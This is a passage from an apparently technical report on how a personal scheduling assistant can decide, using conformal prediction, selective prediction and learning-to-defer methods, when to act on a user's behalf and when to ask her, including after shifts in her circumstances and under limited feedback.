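If the groups don't overlap, the developer can run hierarchical conformal prediction separately in each. For overlapping groups, Min and colleagues describe BatchGCP, a method by Jung and colleagues that starts from a common cutoff and adds an adjustment for every group a case belongs to. If the common cutoff is 0.80 and the adjustments are 0.08 for freelancers and 0.05 for evenings, a freelancer's evening invitation gets a cutoff of 0.93. The method fits all the adjustments together by minimising a loss. For a 90% target, this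 loss penalises a cutoff that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, which pushes the cutoff towards the 90th percentile of the scores in every group. A final conformal step then protects the average coverage across all cases.

In Min and colleagues' analysis, the error in a group's coverage shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of calibration cases, so halving it takes about four times as much data. They assume that the cases are independent, but decisions from the same user are not. A developer could use only one decision per user, but would have to discard most of the data.

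This can help the tenth of users with 50% coverage if they share a trait that the developer recorded. For example, if most of them are shift workers and the developer has made shift workers a group, that group's cutoff will rise until its coverage averages 90%. Without such a trait, they will stay scattered among groups whose average coverage looks fine.

The groups can also come from the data. For networks such as documents that cite each other, Min and colleagues first detect communities from the links, then replace each score with its rank within its community, which makes scores comparable across communities. An assistant could also group people who have made similar choices, which is the idea behind the collaborative filtering in the permission study. The coverage of each group then depends on sorting people correctly, and an assistant could easily put a new user with three decisions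 in the wrong group.

Smaller groups fit their members better but contain fewer people to calibrate on. If a company divides 200 users into ten equal groups and uses half of each group for fitting, ten people per group are left for calibration. With a 90% target, the infinite score has 1/11 of the weight, so the cutoff has to cover 99% of the weight of the actual scores. One or two hard-to-predict members would then cause the assistant to ask nearly everyone in the group about nearly everything. A group that fits an atypical user perfectly may contain only her, which leaves the assistant with just her own 20 decisions.

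## Which guarantees hold when the user's circumstances change?

The guarantees so far all require the user's next decision to resemble those in the calibration data. A change in her life can violate this requirement in two ways. If she starts a new job, she receives different invitations but may answer each one by the same rule as before, which statisticians call covariate shift. If she has a child, the invitations may stay the same while her answers change. A new job is easier to correct for because the assistant sees the new invitations as soon as they arrive, but it can detect a new rule only from her answers.

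### Different invitations, same rule

Covariate shift can lower coverage even if the user hasn't changed her mind. Suppose one in five of her invitations used to come from clients, and in her new sales job five in six do. If the assistant's lists contain her choice for 70% of client invitations and 95% of other invitations, its average coverage falls from 90% to about 74% when she changes jobs.

Tibshirani and colleagues developed weighted conformal prediction for this problem in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. The method weights each past decision by the likelihood ratio, which is how common that kind of invitation is now divided by how common it was before. The ratio is about 4.2 for client invitations and 0.21 for the rest. Only the proportion between the weights matters, here 20 to 1, so weights of 5 and 0.25 work equally well.

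In the earlier example of exchangeability, each of the 21 undated cards was equally likely to be the latest. After the new job, a card with a client invitation is 20 times as likely to be the latest as one without. Dividing a card's weight by the total weight gives its probability of being the latest. The method sets the cutoff so that the cards scoring above it have a combined probability of at most 10%, which restores the 90% guarantee.

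Like the unweighted method, the weighted method gives the new decision an infinite score. Suppose 4 of the 20 calibration decisions were about clients and have a total weight of 20, while the other 16 have a total weight of 4. A new client invitation adds 5, which makes 29, so the infinite score has 17% of the weight. This is more than the permitted 10%, so the list must contain every option and the assistant asks.

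If the new invitation isn't from a client, its weight is 0.25 and the infinite score has about 1% of the total weight, so the assistant can leave answers off the list. But each of the four client decisions has 21% of the weight, so the cutoff can't be lower than the highest of their scores. The lists for ordinary invitations may therefore be longer than before she changed jobs.

The effective sample size of the 20 decisions is now about six. With 40 calibration decisions in the same proportions, the infinite score would have 5/53 (9.4%) of the weight for a client invitation, just low enough for the assistant to begin leaving answers off the list. If someone receives ten invitations a week, it may be simpler for the assistant to ask about all of them for a week and recalibrate on the new answers alone, since nine are enough for a 90% target. Weighting is more useful for decisions that come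 up once a month.

### Estimating the weights

The developer rarely knows the likelihood ratio but can estimate it without any new answers from the user. Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If the classifier gives an invitation a probability p of being new, that invitation's weight is p/(1 − p).

The test used 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. Each of the 5,000 trials used a quarter of the data for calibration and resampled part of the rest to create a shift. The target coverage was 90%.

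| Test data and method | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| No shift, ordinary method | 90.2% |
| Shift, ordinary method | 82.2% |
| Shift, true weights | 90.8% |
| Shift, estimated weights | 91.0% |

Coverage varied more from trial to trial when weights were used to correct for a shift than when there was no shift. When the weights were exact, the smaller effective sample size fully explained the difference. The experiment had about 375 calibration cases and 190 new ones for estimating the weights, far more than one user supplies in her first weeks at a new job.

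One of the two classifiers sometimes assigned a probability of 1 that a case was new, which made the weight infinite. Tibshirani and colleagues therefore kept its probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99. For the assistant, a probability of 1 can be a warning. If every new invitation mentions a manager whose name never appeared before, the old decisions may be no help in predicting how she will answer, and the assistant should ask.

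A developer who believes that only the mix of senders has changed can instead compare the share of invitations from each type of sender, as in the example above. This needs much less data than comparing whole invitations, but it assumes that client invitations in the new job are like those in the old one.

The guarantee still holds only on average over calibration samples, and a shift makes it harder to limit how far coverage can fall with an unlucky sample. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the likelihood ratio is about 21 for one group of cases and 0.99 for all others. Most cases have barely changed in frequency, but a bound that scales with the largest ratio is as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller, so 20 decisions would count as less than one.

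### Same invitations, different answers

Weights based on the invitations can't correct for a change in how the user answers them, such as after the arrival of a new child. If eight o'clock calls are as common as before, their weight is 1, so the old acceptances count in full even though the user now declines these calls.

In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) calculated how much coverage such a change can remove. They measured the change by total-variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. If she used to accept 60% of a certain kind of call and now accepts 30%, the distance between the distributions of her old and new answers to those calls is 0.3.

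In their method, the developer gives each past decision i a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. The loss of coverage is then at most

(sum of wᵢdᵢ) / (1 + sum of wᵢ),

where dᵢ is the distance between the distribution of the whole record and its distribution after the newest decision swaps places with decision i. If the swap makes no difference, dᵢ is zero and that decision costs no coverage.

Suppose 15 of the 20 calibration decisions predate the change and have a swap distance of 0.3, while the other five have a distance of zero. With equal weights, coverage drops by at most 15 × 0.3/21, or about 21 percentage points, so the guarantee falls from 90% to about 69%.

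A swap usually makes a larger difference than the change in a single decision, because it puts two decisions in the wrong place. If decisions are independent and the distance between an old one and a new one is d, the swap distance can be as large as 2d − d². If d is 0.3, the swap distance can be 0.51, which would reduce the guarantee to 54%.

These are worst cases. Suppose the child makes 30% of the user's answers more surprising to the predictor than any earlier answer and leaves the rest unchanged. With 15 old decisions, five new ones and no tied scores, average coverage is 73%. If 40% of the lists contained a single option, up to two thirds of the assistant's actions could still be wrong.

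Coverage is lowest immediately after the change, when all 20 decisions predate it. In this example it averages 63%, because the lists miss all the surprising answers. Ramos and colleagues show that a shift in new cases alters the whole distribution of coverage across calibration samples, not just its average. Here the shift multiplies every user's coverage by 0.7, so coverage for the unluckiest tenth of users, previously below 82%, is now below 57%.

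The assistant could check for such a drop by comparing its lists with the user's next 20 answers. If it raised an alarm at five misses, it would catch this change about nine times in ten. By then the two weeks of lowest coverage would be over, and the user would have had to answer all 20 invitations herself.

### How fast to forget

If the developer knows when the change happened, the simplest response is to drop the decisions made before it. But that leaves five decisions, and a 90% target needs at least nine.

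The assistant can compromise by keeping the 15 old decisions at a lower weight. Their combined weight must be at least 4 before it can leave any answer off the list. At exactly 4, with a swap distance of 0.3, the loss is at most 4 × 0.3/10, or 12 percentage points, so a 90% target gives a 78% guarantee. No other weights give a higher guarantee at that target while still allowing shorter lists.

Lowering the target would be better. With an 80% target and only the five new decisions, the cutoff is the highest of their scores, and coverage averages 5/6, or 83%, however large the change was. This guarantee is stronger than the 78% from a nominal 90% target, and the developer doesn't have to guess the distance.

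If the developer doesn't know when the user's circumstances changed, they can give each past decision ρ times the weight of the one after it, with ρ below 1, so that older decisions count less. Barber and colleagues prove that if the last change happened k decisions ago, the loss of coverage is at most ρᵏ, even if the old and new decisions have nothing in common.

With a 90% target, ρ has to be above 0.9, which limits how quickly the assistant can discount old decisions. At 0.9 or below, the weights add up to less than 10 however long the record is, so the infinite score always has more than 10% of the total and the assistant always asks. With ρ = 0.95, 20 decisions are enough for shorter lists, but the possible loss falls below five percentage points only after 59 decisions, or about six weeks for one user making ten a week.

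The developer must also set the weights without looking at the answers. Discarding a few old decisions because they look out of character loses the guarantee. But if a user tells the assistant that her child was born in March, much as Kozierok and Maes hoped users would do, the developer can use that date to set the weights because it comes from outside the data. If nothing changed, fixed weights do not reduce coverage, though the lists may be longer or vary more in length.

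### Tests of fading weights

Barber and colleagues tested ρ = 0.99 on two simulated series of 2,000 cases and on 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states. All three tasks were to predict a number, with a 90% target. For the results in the last column, the predictor itself also gave more weight to recent data.

| Data | Equal weights | Fading weights | Fading weights and predictor |
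|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, two abrupt changes | 83.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Simulation, gradual drift | 83.8% | 88.8% | 90.7% |
| Electricity | 85.2% | 89.0% | 89.3% |

With equal weights, coverage fell steeply after each abrupt change, which the averages do not show. When Barber and colleagues shuffled the electricity records, which made them exchangeable, all three methods had coverage between 89.9% and 90.8%, so the change over time had caused the shortfall.

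Updating the predictor was as important as updating the cutoff. After the abrupt changes, fading weights alone increased the average width of the ranges from 5.99 to 6.83, because the old predictor was wrong more often and wider ranges were needed to cover its errors. Also updating the predictor reduced the average width to 4.13. Likewise, an assistant that only loosens its cutoff after the child is born will ask many more questions until it has learned the new answers.

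The same weights would do little for a user with 20 calibration decisions, because with ρ = 0.99 the oldest decision would still have a weight of 0.82.

### Correcting after every miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, take a different approach and make no assumption about how the data change. Their method adjusts the permitted miss rate after every decision. If α is the target miss rate and αₜ the rate used for decision t, the next rate is

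αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the list missed the user's choice and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a target of 0.1 and a step of 0.05, each list that contains her choice raises the permitted rate by 0.005, and each miss lowers it by 0.045. One miss therefore cancels nine successes.

Suppose the permitted rate is 0.1 and the assistant misses twice in a row. The rate falls to 0.055 and then to 0.01. With 20 calibration decisions, any rate below 1/21 requires listing every option, so the assistant asks about the next eight invitations while the rate rises to 0.05.

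The guarantee follows from simple bookkeeping. If the permitted rate falls below zero, the list contains everything and can't miss, so the rate rises again. If it goes above one, the list is empty and must miss, so the rate falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since every miss and every success moves it by a fixed amount, the number of misses can't stray far from the target. After T decisions, the average miss rate differs from α by at most

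(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ),

where α₁ is the starting rate. This holds for any sequence of invitations and answers, even one that an enemy has designed. Starting at 0.1, the difference is at most 0.19 after 100 decisions with a step of 0.05, and at most 0.09 after 1,000 decisions with a step of 0.01.

Those figures understate the method's guarantee because they allow for both too many and too few misses, and most of the 0.19 covers too few. The same argument limits the number of misses to αT + (α₁ + γ)/γ, which is at most 13 in 100 decisions with the larger step and 111 in 1,000 with the smaller one.

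### Why the average doesn't protect the weeks after a change

The limit applies to the whole record, so months of accurate predictions can offset a week of misses. Suppose the user is unusually predictable for a month, and all 40 lists contain her choice. The permitted miss rate rises from 0.1 to 0.3, so the lists get shorter and the assistant acts more often. If her circumstances then change, the assistant can miss six times in a row before the rate is low enough for it to ask about everything. Without the predictable month, it could have missed only twice. Six misses in 46 decisions is a rate of 13%, well within the bound, but all six could be replies to clients in the same week.

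*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one, because coverage holds only on average over the data stream.

A larger step shortens the bad period. Gibbs and Candès work out an average case in which the miss rate depends on the permitted rate in a simple way. If the assistant now needs a permitted rate of 0.02 to miss 10% of the time but is still using 0.1, it misses about 17% of the time at first. With a step of 0.05, the excess over 10% halves every 15 decisions. With a step of 0.005, each halving takes about 150 decisions, or 15 weeks for a user with ten invitations a week. But a larger step also makes the assistant alternate between asking too much and asking too little, even when the user's circumstances haven't changed.

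Gibbs and Candès used the 0.005 step to predict the daily volatility of share prices, recalculating the cutoff each day from the previous 1,250 trading days. They measured coverage over 500-day windows. For the four shares they present in detail, the adaptive method's coverage differed from 90% by no more than would be expected by chance. With a fixed permitted rate, coverage moved far from 90%, including for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They chose these four shares out of 12 because the fixed method had clearly failed on them, but they report that the adaptive method did well on all 12.

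A window of 500 days covers about two years of trading, and for the user in the example 500 decisions would take almost a year. The results therefore show that the method recovers from a crisis, but they are weak evidence about how it performs in the first two weeks of one. In the stock market, the outcome is also public every evening, whereas an assistant that declines a meeting without asking doesn't find out whether it was wrong and so can't make the update.

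### Thresholds after a change

Selective prediction has the same weakness as conformal prediction, because the binomial bound assumes that the source of the decisions doesn't change. Suppose the assistant acts on the same share of ordinary and client invitations, and is wrong in 2% of its actions on ordinary invitations and 15% of those on client invitations. Its overall error rate when it acts was 4.6% in the user's old job and is almost 13% in the new one, because client invitations are now a larger share of the total. Neither the threshold nor the user's rule has changed.

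Chow's rule is less vulnerable to this kind of change. It applies to each invitation separately, so the mix of invitations doesn't matter as long as the estimated probability of a mistake is right. The record has only four client invitations, so the estimate may well be wrong for clients, but the developer can correct it without changing the threshold.

If the user's answers change, both approaches fail without lowering the confidence score. The eight o'clock call looks the same as before, so the assistant still gives "accept" a score of 0.95. If she now accepts only half of these calls and a mistake is 20 times as bad as a question, accepting a call has an expected loss of 10, compared with 1 for asking.

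A developer can adapt the binomial test to covariate shift by rejection sampling, which means discarding old decisions at random so that the rest have the same mix as the new invitations. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* compares this and other alternatives with weighted cutoffs. In the example, the developer would keep all four client decisions and each of the other 16 with a probability of one in 20, leaving about five decisions. Even if the assistant would have acted correctly on all five, the upper bound on its error rate would be 45%.

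Rabanser lists deciding whether a model is still suitable after a distribution shift among the directions for future work on selective prediction.

### Deferral when experts come and go

*Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026) criticises most deferral methods for assuming that neither the data nor the experts change over time. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In each round, its system receives a case and a list of the experts currently available, then either predicts or defers to one of them. It learns only whether the option it chose was right, so it sometimes picks one at random to keep learning about the others.

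Under certain assumptions, the system's expected extra loss over T rounds, compared with the best fixed rule, grows no faster than T^(2/3). The bound on the average extra loss per round therefore shrinks slowly, and halving it takes eight times as many rounds.

This guarantee is weak for a user whose answers change, because it compares the assistant with a fixed rule. If she accepts eight o'clock calls for six months and declines them for the next six, a rule that ignores the date is wrong about half the time, and an assistant could meet the guarantee with the same error rate. The proof also assumes that one rule in the chosen family is the best possible in every round, an assumption that a change in her answers can easily violate.

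The random choices are a more immediate problem. In the main theorem, the system chooses at random with probability 1/2 at first and t^(−1/3) later, which is still 22% in round 100. About 30 of the first 100 invitations would therefore get a random response. With three possible answers plus "ask", about 23 of those responses would be replies sent in the user's name. Few users would accept this, but an assistant could explore by asking the user instead.

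Dang and colleagues tested the system on 100,000 news articles, each on one of four topics, with three simulated experts. Each expert at first knew two topics perfectly and guessed on the other two. In the hardest test, the experts' availability varied and their knowledge gradually shifted to different topics. The first expert's knowledge, for example, shifted from topics 1 and 2 to topics 3 and 4. Over five runs, the system mostly consulted experts who were right, its loss stayed stable and its accuracy rose.

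When the expert is the user and her answer is right by definition, asking her is as safe after a change as before it. Only her availability varies, for instance when she is on a plane. The assistant's predictor does go out of date, and the experiment suggests that retraining it this way would take too long. In the news test, the system made half of its choices at random for the first 400 rounds, which is ten times the user's whole record of 40 decisions (20 for fitting and 20 for calibration).

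## What if the assistant learns the user's choice only by asking?

When the assistant declines a meeting without asking, it usually never finds out what the user would have chosen, and her silence doesn't mean she approved. It gets reliable answers only for the invitations it asked about, and it asked about those because it was unsure.

Suppose the assistant handles 100 invitations a season. It acts on the 60 it is confident about and asks about the other 40. The table gives invented figures for one season before the user has a child and one season after.

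| Invitations | Number | Answers seen | Wrong predictions before | Wrong predictions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, so it acts | 60 | 0 | 3 | 18 |
| Unsure, so it asks | 40 | 40 | 16 | 16 |

The error rate among the assistant's actions rises from 5% in the first season to 30% in the second. The developer can check only the predictions where the assistant asked, and 40% of those are wrong in both seasons. A developer who calibrates on the user's answers will therefore set a threshold that is much too strict in the first season and won't detect the change in the second. Counting silence as approval is no better, because if the user never objects, the estimated error rate is zero in both seasons.

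Overconfidence is also harder to correct than underconfidence. If the assistant underestimates its accuracy on suppliers' invitations, it keeps asking and finds that its predictions are right more often than it expected. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) explain in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* that if it overestimates its accuracy, it acts without asking and so doesn't get the answers that would expose the mistake. For example, an assistant that is right about suppliers 70% of the time has a 17% chance of getting its first five predictions right. If it then stops asking, it won't find out that its accuracy is only 70%.

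### Asking at random

The remedy is for the assistant to ask about a random sample of the cases where it is confident, at a rate the developer knows. Suppose it is confident about 600 invitations and asks about a random 10% of them. It gets 60 answers, and three show that its prediction was wrong. Each answer represents ten invitations, so the developer estimates that 30 of the 600 predictions were wrong, or 5%.

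The weights matter when the developer combines these answers with the rest. The assistant asked about all 400 unsure invitations, so each of those answers counts once. If 160 of those predictions were wrong, the estimated share of wrong predictions over all 1,000 invitations is (3 × 10 + 160)/1,000, or 19%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 163/460, or 35%. The weighted estimate, which uses inverse-probability weighting, is correct on average because each wrong prediction on a confident invitation has one chance in ten of counting ten times.

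The assistant can ask at different rates for different kinds of invitation. It could ask about 20% of clients' invitations, giving each answer a weight of 5, and 5% of lunches, giving each answer a weight of 20. It needs to record the rate each time, and the rate can never be zero. Very low rates make the estimate erratic, because at 1% a single wrong prediction counts as 100.

Asking at random provides evidence slowly. If three of 60 answers show that the prediction was wrong, the binomial upper bound on the error rate is 12.4% at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the error rate is at most 5% takes 59 answers with no errors. If the assistant asks about 10% of its confident predictions, collecting those answers takes about 590 invitations for which it has a confident prediction. If it is confident about 60% of invitations, a user who receives ten a week would wait almost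 two years, ten times as long as if the assistant checked every confident prediction.

Random questions are also slow to reveal a change in the user's choices. If the user now declines every eight o'clock call and the assistant still accepts them, it will accept nine on average before a random question reveals the mistake. There is a 5% chance that it will accept at least 28.

### A conformal guarantee from random questions

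Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) built a conformal method for this situation in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*. For each decision, their system either issues a prediction set or asks for the right answer, so it gets no feedback on the sets it issues.

A margin m between 0 and 1 determines the length of the list. The set keeps every answer whose probability is within m of the likeliest answer's. With a margin of 0.3, the list for the supplier's meeting contains only "decline" (0.85, against 0.10 for the next answer), while the list for the colleague's invitation contains two answers (0.55 and 0.35). The method learns which margin to use:

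1. Choose several margins from 0 to 1 and give each a running score of zero.
2. With probability ε, ask the user. Work out the reward each margin would have earned, which is zero if its set would have missed her choice and 1 − m(1 − β) otherwise, where β is the coverage level the developer chose. Add 1 − (1 − reward)/ε to that margin's score.
3. Otherwise, draw a margin at random, favouring those with high scores, and issue its set. Add 1 to every score.

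The reward for a set that contains her choice ranges from β for the widest margin to 1 for the narrowest, which favours short lists. Dividing by ε applies the inverse-probability weight. If ε is 0.1 and a margin's reward is 0.7, the margin's score rises by 1 in 90% of cases and falls by 2 in the other 10%, for an average rise of 0.7.

Skalse and colleagues measure the system by its regret, the reward it loses compared with the best single margin. Over T decisions with K margins, they prove that the expected regret is at most

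ln K/η + εT + (η/ε)T,

where η controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. The middle term comes from the questions, which earn nothing, and the others from learning which margin is best. Setting ε to T^(−1/3) and η to T^(−2/3)√(ln K) gives T^(2/3)(2√(ln K) + 1).

Over 1,000 decisions, the system therefore asks roughly 100 random questions. With ten margins, the expected regret is at most 0.40 per decision. Over a million decisions, it asks roughly 10,000 questions and the limit falls to 0.04.

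An upper limit on regret also gives a lower limit on coverage. With the widest margin, the set contains every answer and the reward is always β, so the system's average reward is at least β minus the average regret. Only sets that contain her choice get a reward, and it is at most 1, so coverage is at least the average reward. This agrees with the paper's coverage bound, β − (2√(ln K) + 1)/T^(1/3). With β at 0.9, expected coverage is at least 50% over 1,000 decisions and 86% over a million.

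These figures count every question as a miss. Leaving the questions out raises the 50% to about 55% of the sets issued, which is still of little use. If the developer plans for 90 decisions or fewer, the guaranteed coverage is below zero. The guarantee also holds only on average over the system's random choices. The paper's version that holds with 95% confidence guarantees no coverage at 1,000 decisions and about 78% at a million.

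These numbers are weak, but the method doesn't need exchangeability. The bound holds for any sequence of invitations and answers fixed in advance, even if the user's answers change halfway through because she has a child. It doesn't cover sequences that depend on what the assistant does, as when a client stops inviting her after the assistant mistakenly declines an invitation.

In practice the method did much better than its bound. Skalse and colleagues tested it on 6,404 language-model requests reworded to disguise their purpose, with 14 possible safety labels. The classifier was trained only on ordinary requests and correctly labeled 59% of the reworded ones. With β at 0.75 and 64 margins, coverage was 72%, compared with a bound of 48%, and the sets averaged three labels. The system asked about only 5% of the requests. Adaptive conformal inference, which was given every answer, produced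 smaller sets at similar coverage.

A personal assistant also gets more feedback than this method assumes. When a set contains two or more options, the assistant asks the user to choose, so it can lack her answer only when the set has a single option. A developer could also use the user's replies to these questions, weighting each by the inverse of the total probability that the assistant would have asked, either at random or because the set had more than one option. The published proof doesn't cover that version.

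### When some feedback follows an action

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, study robots that learn by copying a person who corrects them from time to time. Like adaptive conformal inference, their method makes an adjustment after each answer it sees, but it moves the cutoff q directly:

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + (γ/pₜ)(errₜ − α).

Here pₜ is the probability of seeing the answer. As before, α is the target miss rate, γ is the step size, and errₜ indicates whether there was a miss. If no answer arrives, the cutoff does not change.

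An assistant that asks at random 10% of the time could use this rule, because it knows pₜ. With a constant step γ and scores between 0 and 1, the average miss rate over T decisions differs from the target by at most (1 + γ/p)/(γT), which is three percentage points for a step of 0.05 and 1,000 decisions. Zhao and colleagues state the bound for every run, but their proof averages over which answers the system receives. The bound can't hold for every run, because in an unlucky one no answers arrive and the cutoff never moves.

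The 3-point bound is much tighter than the previous method's 40 points, 10 of which come from counting questions as misses. But this rule controls only how often the lists miss, so an assistant can meet the target by alternating between lists that are too long and too short. With these settings, one observed miss raises the cutoff by 0.45, almost half its range. A step of 0.01 reduces that jump to 0.09 but loosens the bound to 11 points.

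Zhao and colleagues tested their system on a person who changes her mind. A simulated robot learned to carry a cup to one place, and after several rounds the simulated expert's goal changed to another place. Their system increased the share of time under human control from about 20% to about 60%. A comparison system, which relied largely on disagreement between three copies of its model, stayed near 30%. All three copies had learned from the same old demonstrations, so their predictions could still match each other on the old goal. The new system's miss rate peaked at 40% and settled at 20%, compared with 100% and 40% for the comparison system.

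The corrections in these experiments came at random, 20% of the time, whether or not the robot was making a mistake. In another test, with a real robot arm, the software prompted the person at that rate. Without prompts, people are more likely to step in when something goes wrong, and then the probability in the formula is unknown.

Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, assume that the user gives each of the system's answers a thumbs up or thumbs down. The system learns whether it was right but not what the right answer was, which researchers call bandit feedback. The system can learn about many thresholds from one reaction. If the assistant acts on a prediction with a score of 0.85 and the user objects, every threshold up to 0.85 would have led to the same mistake.

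Lee, Jung and Park's method directly limits the error rate among actions, and it allows requests to change in response to the system's earlier actions. The number of wrong actions can exceed the permitted share by an amount that grows with √T. Suppose an assistant acts on 600 of 1,000 decisions with a 5% limit, which permits 30 mistakes. One term in the bound allows 19 more, for an error rate of about 8%, and the term for learning raises it further. They report that the method controlled the error rate on factual questions and in simulated conversations, including when the questions changed over time.

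### Fewer mistakes under stronger assumptions

*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the system sees an answer only when it abstains. The system chooses from a finite list of N rules, each of which gives a response or abstains in each case. Like El-Yaniv and Wiener's method, it discards any rule that an answer contradicts and follows the remaining rules when they agree. When they disagree, it asks with probability p and otherwise acts on any remaining rule that doesn't abstain.

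The analysis compares the system with the best rule in the list that makes no mistakes. With N rules, T decisions and p set to √(N/T), the numbers of mistakes and extra questions both grow roughly with √(NT), even if an adversary picks each case after seeing the system's earlier choices. With ten rules and 1,000 decisions, p is 0.1 and the system asks on average at most about 100 extra questions. But the explicit bound on mistakes, at 95% confidence, is above 5,000, which is more than the number of decisions, so it offers no protection at that scale.

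Under stronger assumptions, an assistant can avoid wrong actions entirely. In *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues (2026) assume that cases are drawn independently from one source and that the cases with a given answer form a convex region. Any case between two with the same answer then has that answer too. For example, if the user declines meetings at four and at five, she also declines one at half past four. Their cautious method acts only on cases that lie between known cases with the same answer, so it never errs and needs no random questions.

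If the hour alone determines the answer, the expected number of questions is at most 2N ln(T + 1), where N is now the number of possible answers. With three answers, that is at most about 22 questions in the first 40 invitations and 41 in the first 1,000. For d ≥ 2 features, the number grows with the dth power of ln T, and the method starts asking less often only once the number of cases is exponential in d. Real invitations have many features, so the method would ask about nearly every invitation for years. A looser version that also guesses near known cases did better than its rivals on questions from Quora, but it has no comparable guarantee.

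These assumptions can easily fail for a person. If a user declines early and late meetings but accepts them at noon, the hours she declines don't form a convex region, so the method could decline a noon meeting that she would accept. The independence of the cases also matters, because Réveillard and colleagues show that if invitations keep arriving at hours where her answer is still uncertain, any method must keep asking questions or making mistakes.

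Saketos and colleagues also assume a stable source, but their expert has a backlog. Their system adds a case to a queue and gets the answer only when the expert reaches it. For the assistant, the queue is the questions waiting for the user while she is on a plane. Each new question delays the others, so the threshold for acting falls as the queue grows. This is Chow's rule with a penalty for asking that includes the future delay.

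To avoid premature confidence, their method calculates a lower bound on its accuracy at each confidence level and treats that bound as the true accuracy. It asks often at first and less as evidence accumulates. Over 1,000 decisions, the assistant must make 40 correct predictions in a row at a given level before it acts if the threshold is 0.8, and 173 if the threshold is 0.95. With the user in the running example, it could meet the first requirement in a few months if the developer used only two or three levels. If conditions stay the same, the method's total extra loss grows no faster than about √(KT), where K is the number of levels.

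Saketos and colleagues tested the new method on mathematics and medical questions, with answers from small language models and a simulated queue. The confidence score was the share of 20 sampled answers that agreed. On the medical questions, the larger of the two main models was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 agreed. A system that treated this score as the true probability of a correct answer fell short of the ideal policy by 20 to 65 times as much as the best version of the new method did.

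Once the lower bound is high enough, though, an assistant using this method stops asking about that kind of case, so it can't detect a later change in the user's answers. An assistant for one person would need both to start cautiously and to ask some random questions afterwards.

### Corrections, reversals and complaints

Users give some feedback without being asked. A complaint, like a thumbs down, shows that an action was wrong but may not show what the user wanted. A correction or reversal, such as accepting a meeting that the assistant declined, usually also shows the user's choice. Both kinds arrive only sometimes, like the feedback in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, but they depend on whether the assistant made a mistake. Nobody knows how often users report these mistakes.

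If the assistant learned only from corrections, every action it got feedback on would be a mistake. Zhao and colleagues' rule would then keep raising the cutoff until the assistant asked about everything. If the assistant counted silence as success, the rule would limit the rate of reported mistakes rather than all mistakes. With a target of 10%, a user who reported only half of the mistakes could end up with 20% of the assistant's actions being wrong.

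To use this feedback, the developer must assume a reporting rate and divide by it. Three complaints in 100 actions suggest six mistakes if the user reports half of them and 30 if she reports a tenth. The rate is also unlikely to be the same for all mistakes, because she can see an unwanted meeting in her calendar but not one that the assistant wrongly declined. Suppose she reports 80% of wrong acceptances and 10% of wrong refusals. If she reverses four acceptances and complains about one refusal, the developer would estimate five wrong acceptances and ten wrong refusals, even though she reported more wrong acceptances.

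The assistant can avoid these assumptions by checking a random share of its actions afterwards, for example by asking whether it was right to decline the supplier. The developer then knows the probability of seeing each answer, and the action doesn't have to wait. The user may approve a refusal because it has already gone out, so these checks will probably miss some mistakes. They could also help estimate how often she reports mistakes, but only slowly. At a 5% error rate, checking 60 of 600 actions finds about three mistakes, too few to tell whether she reports half of the assistant's mistakes or a tenth.
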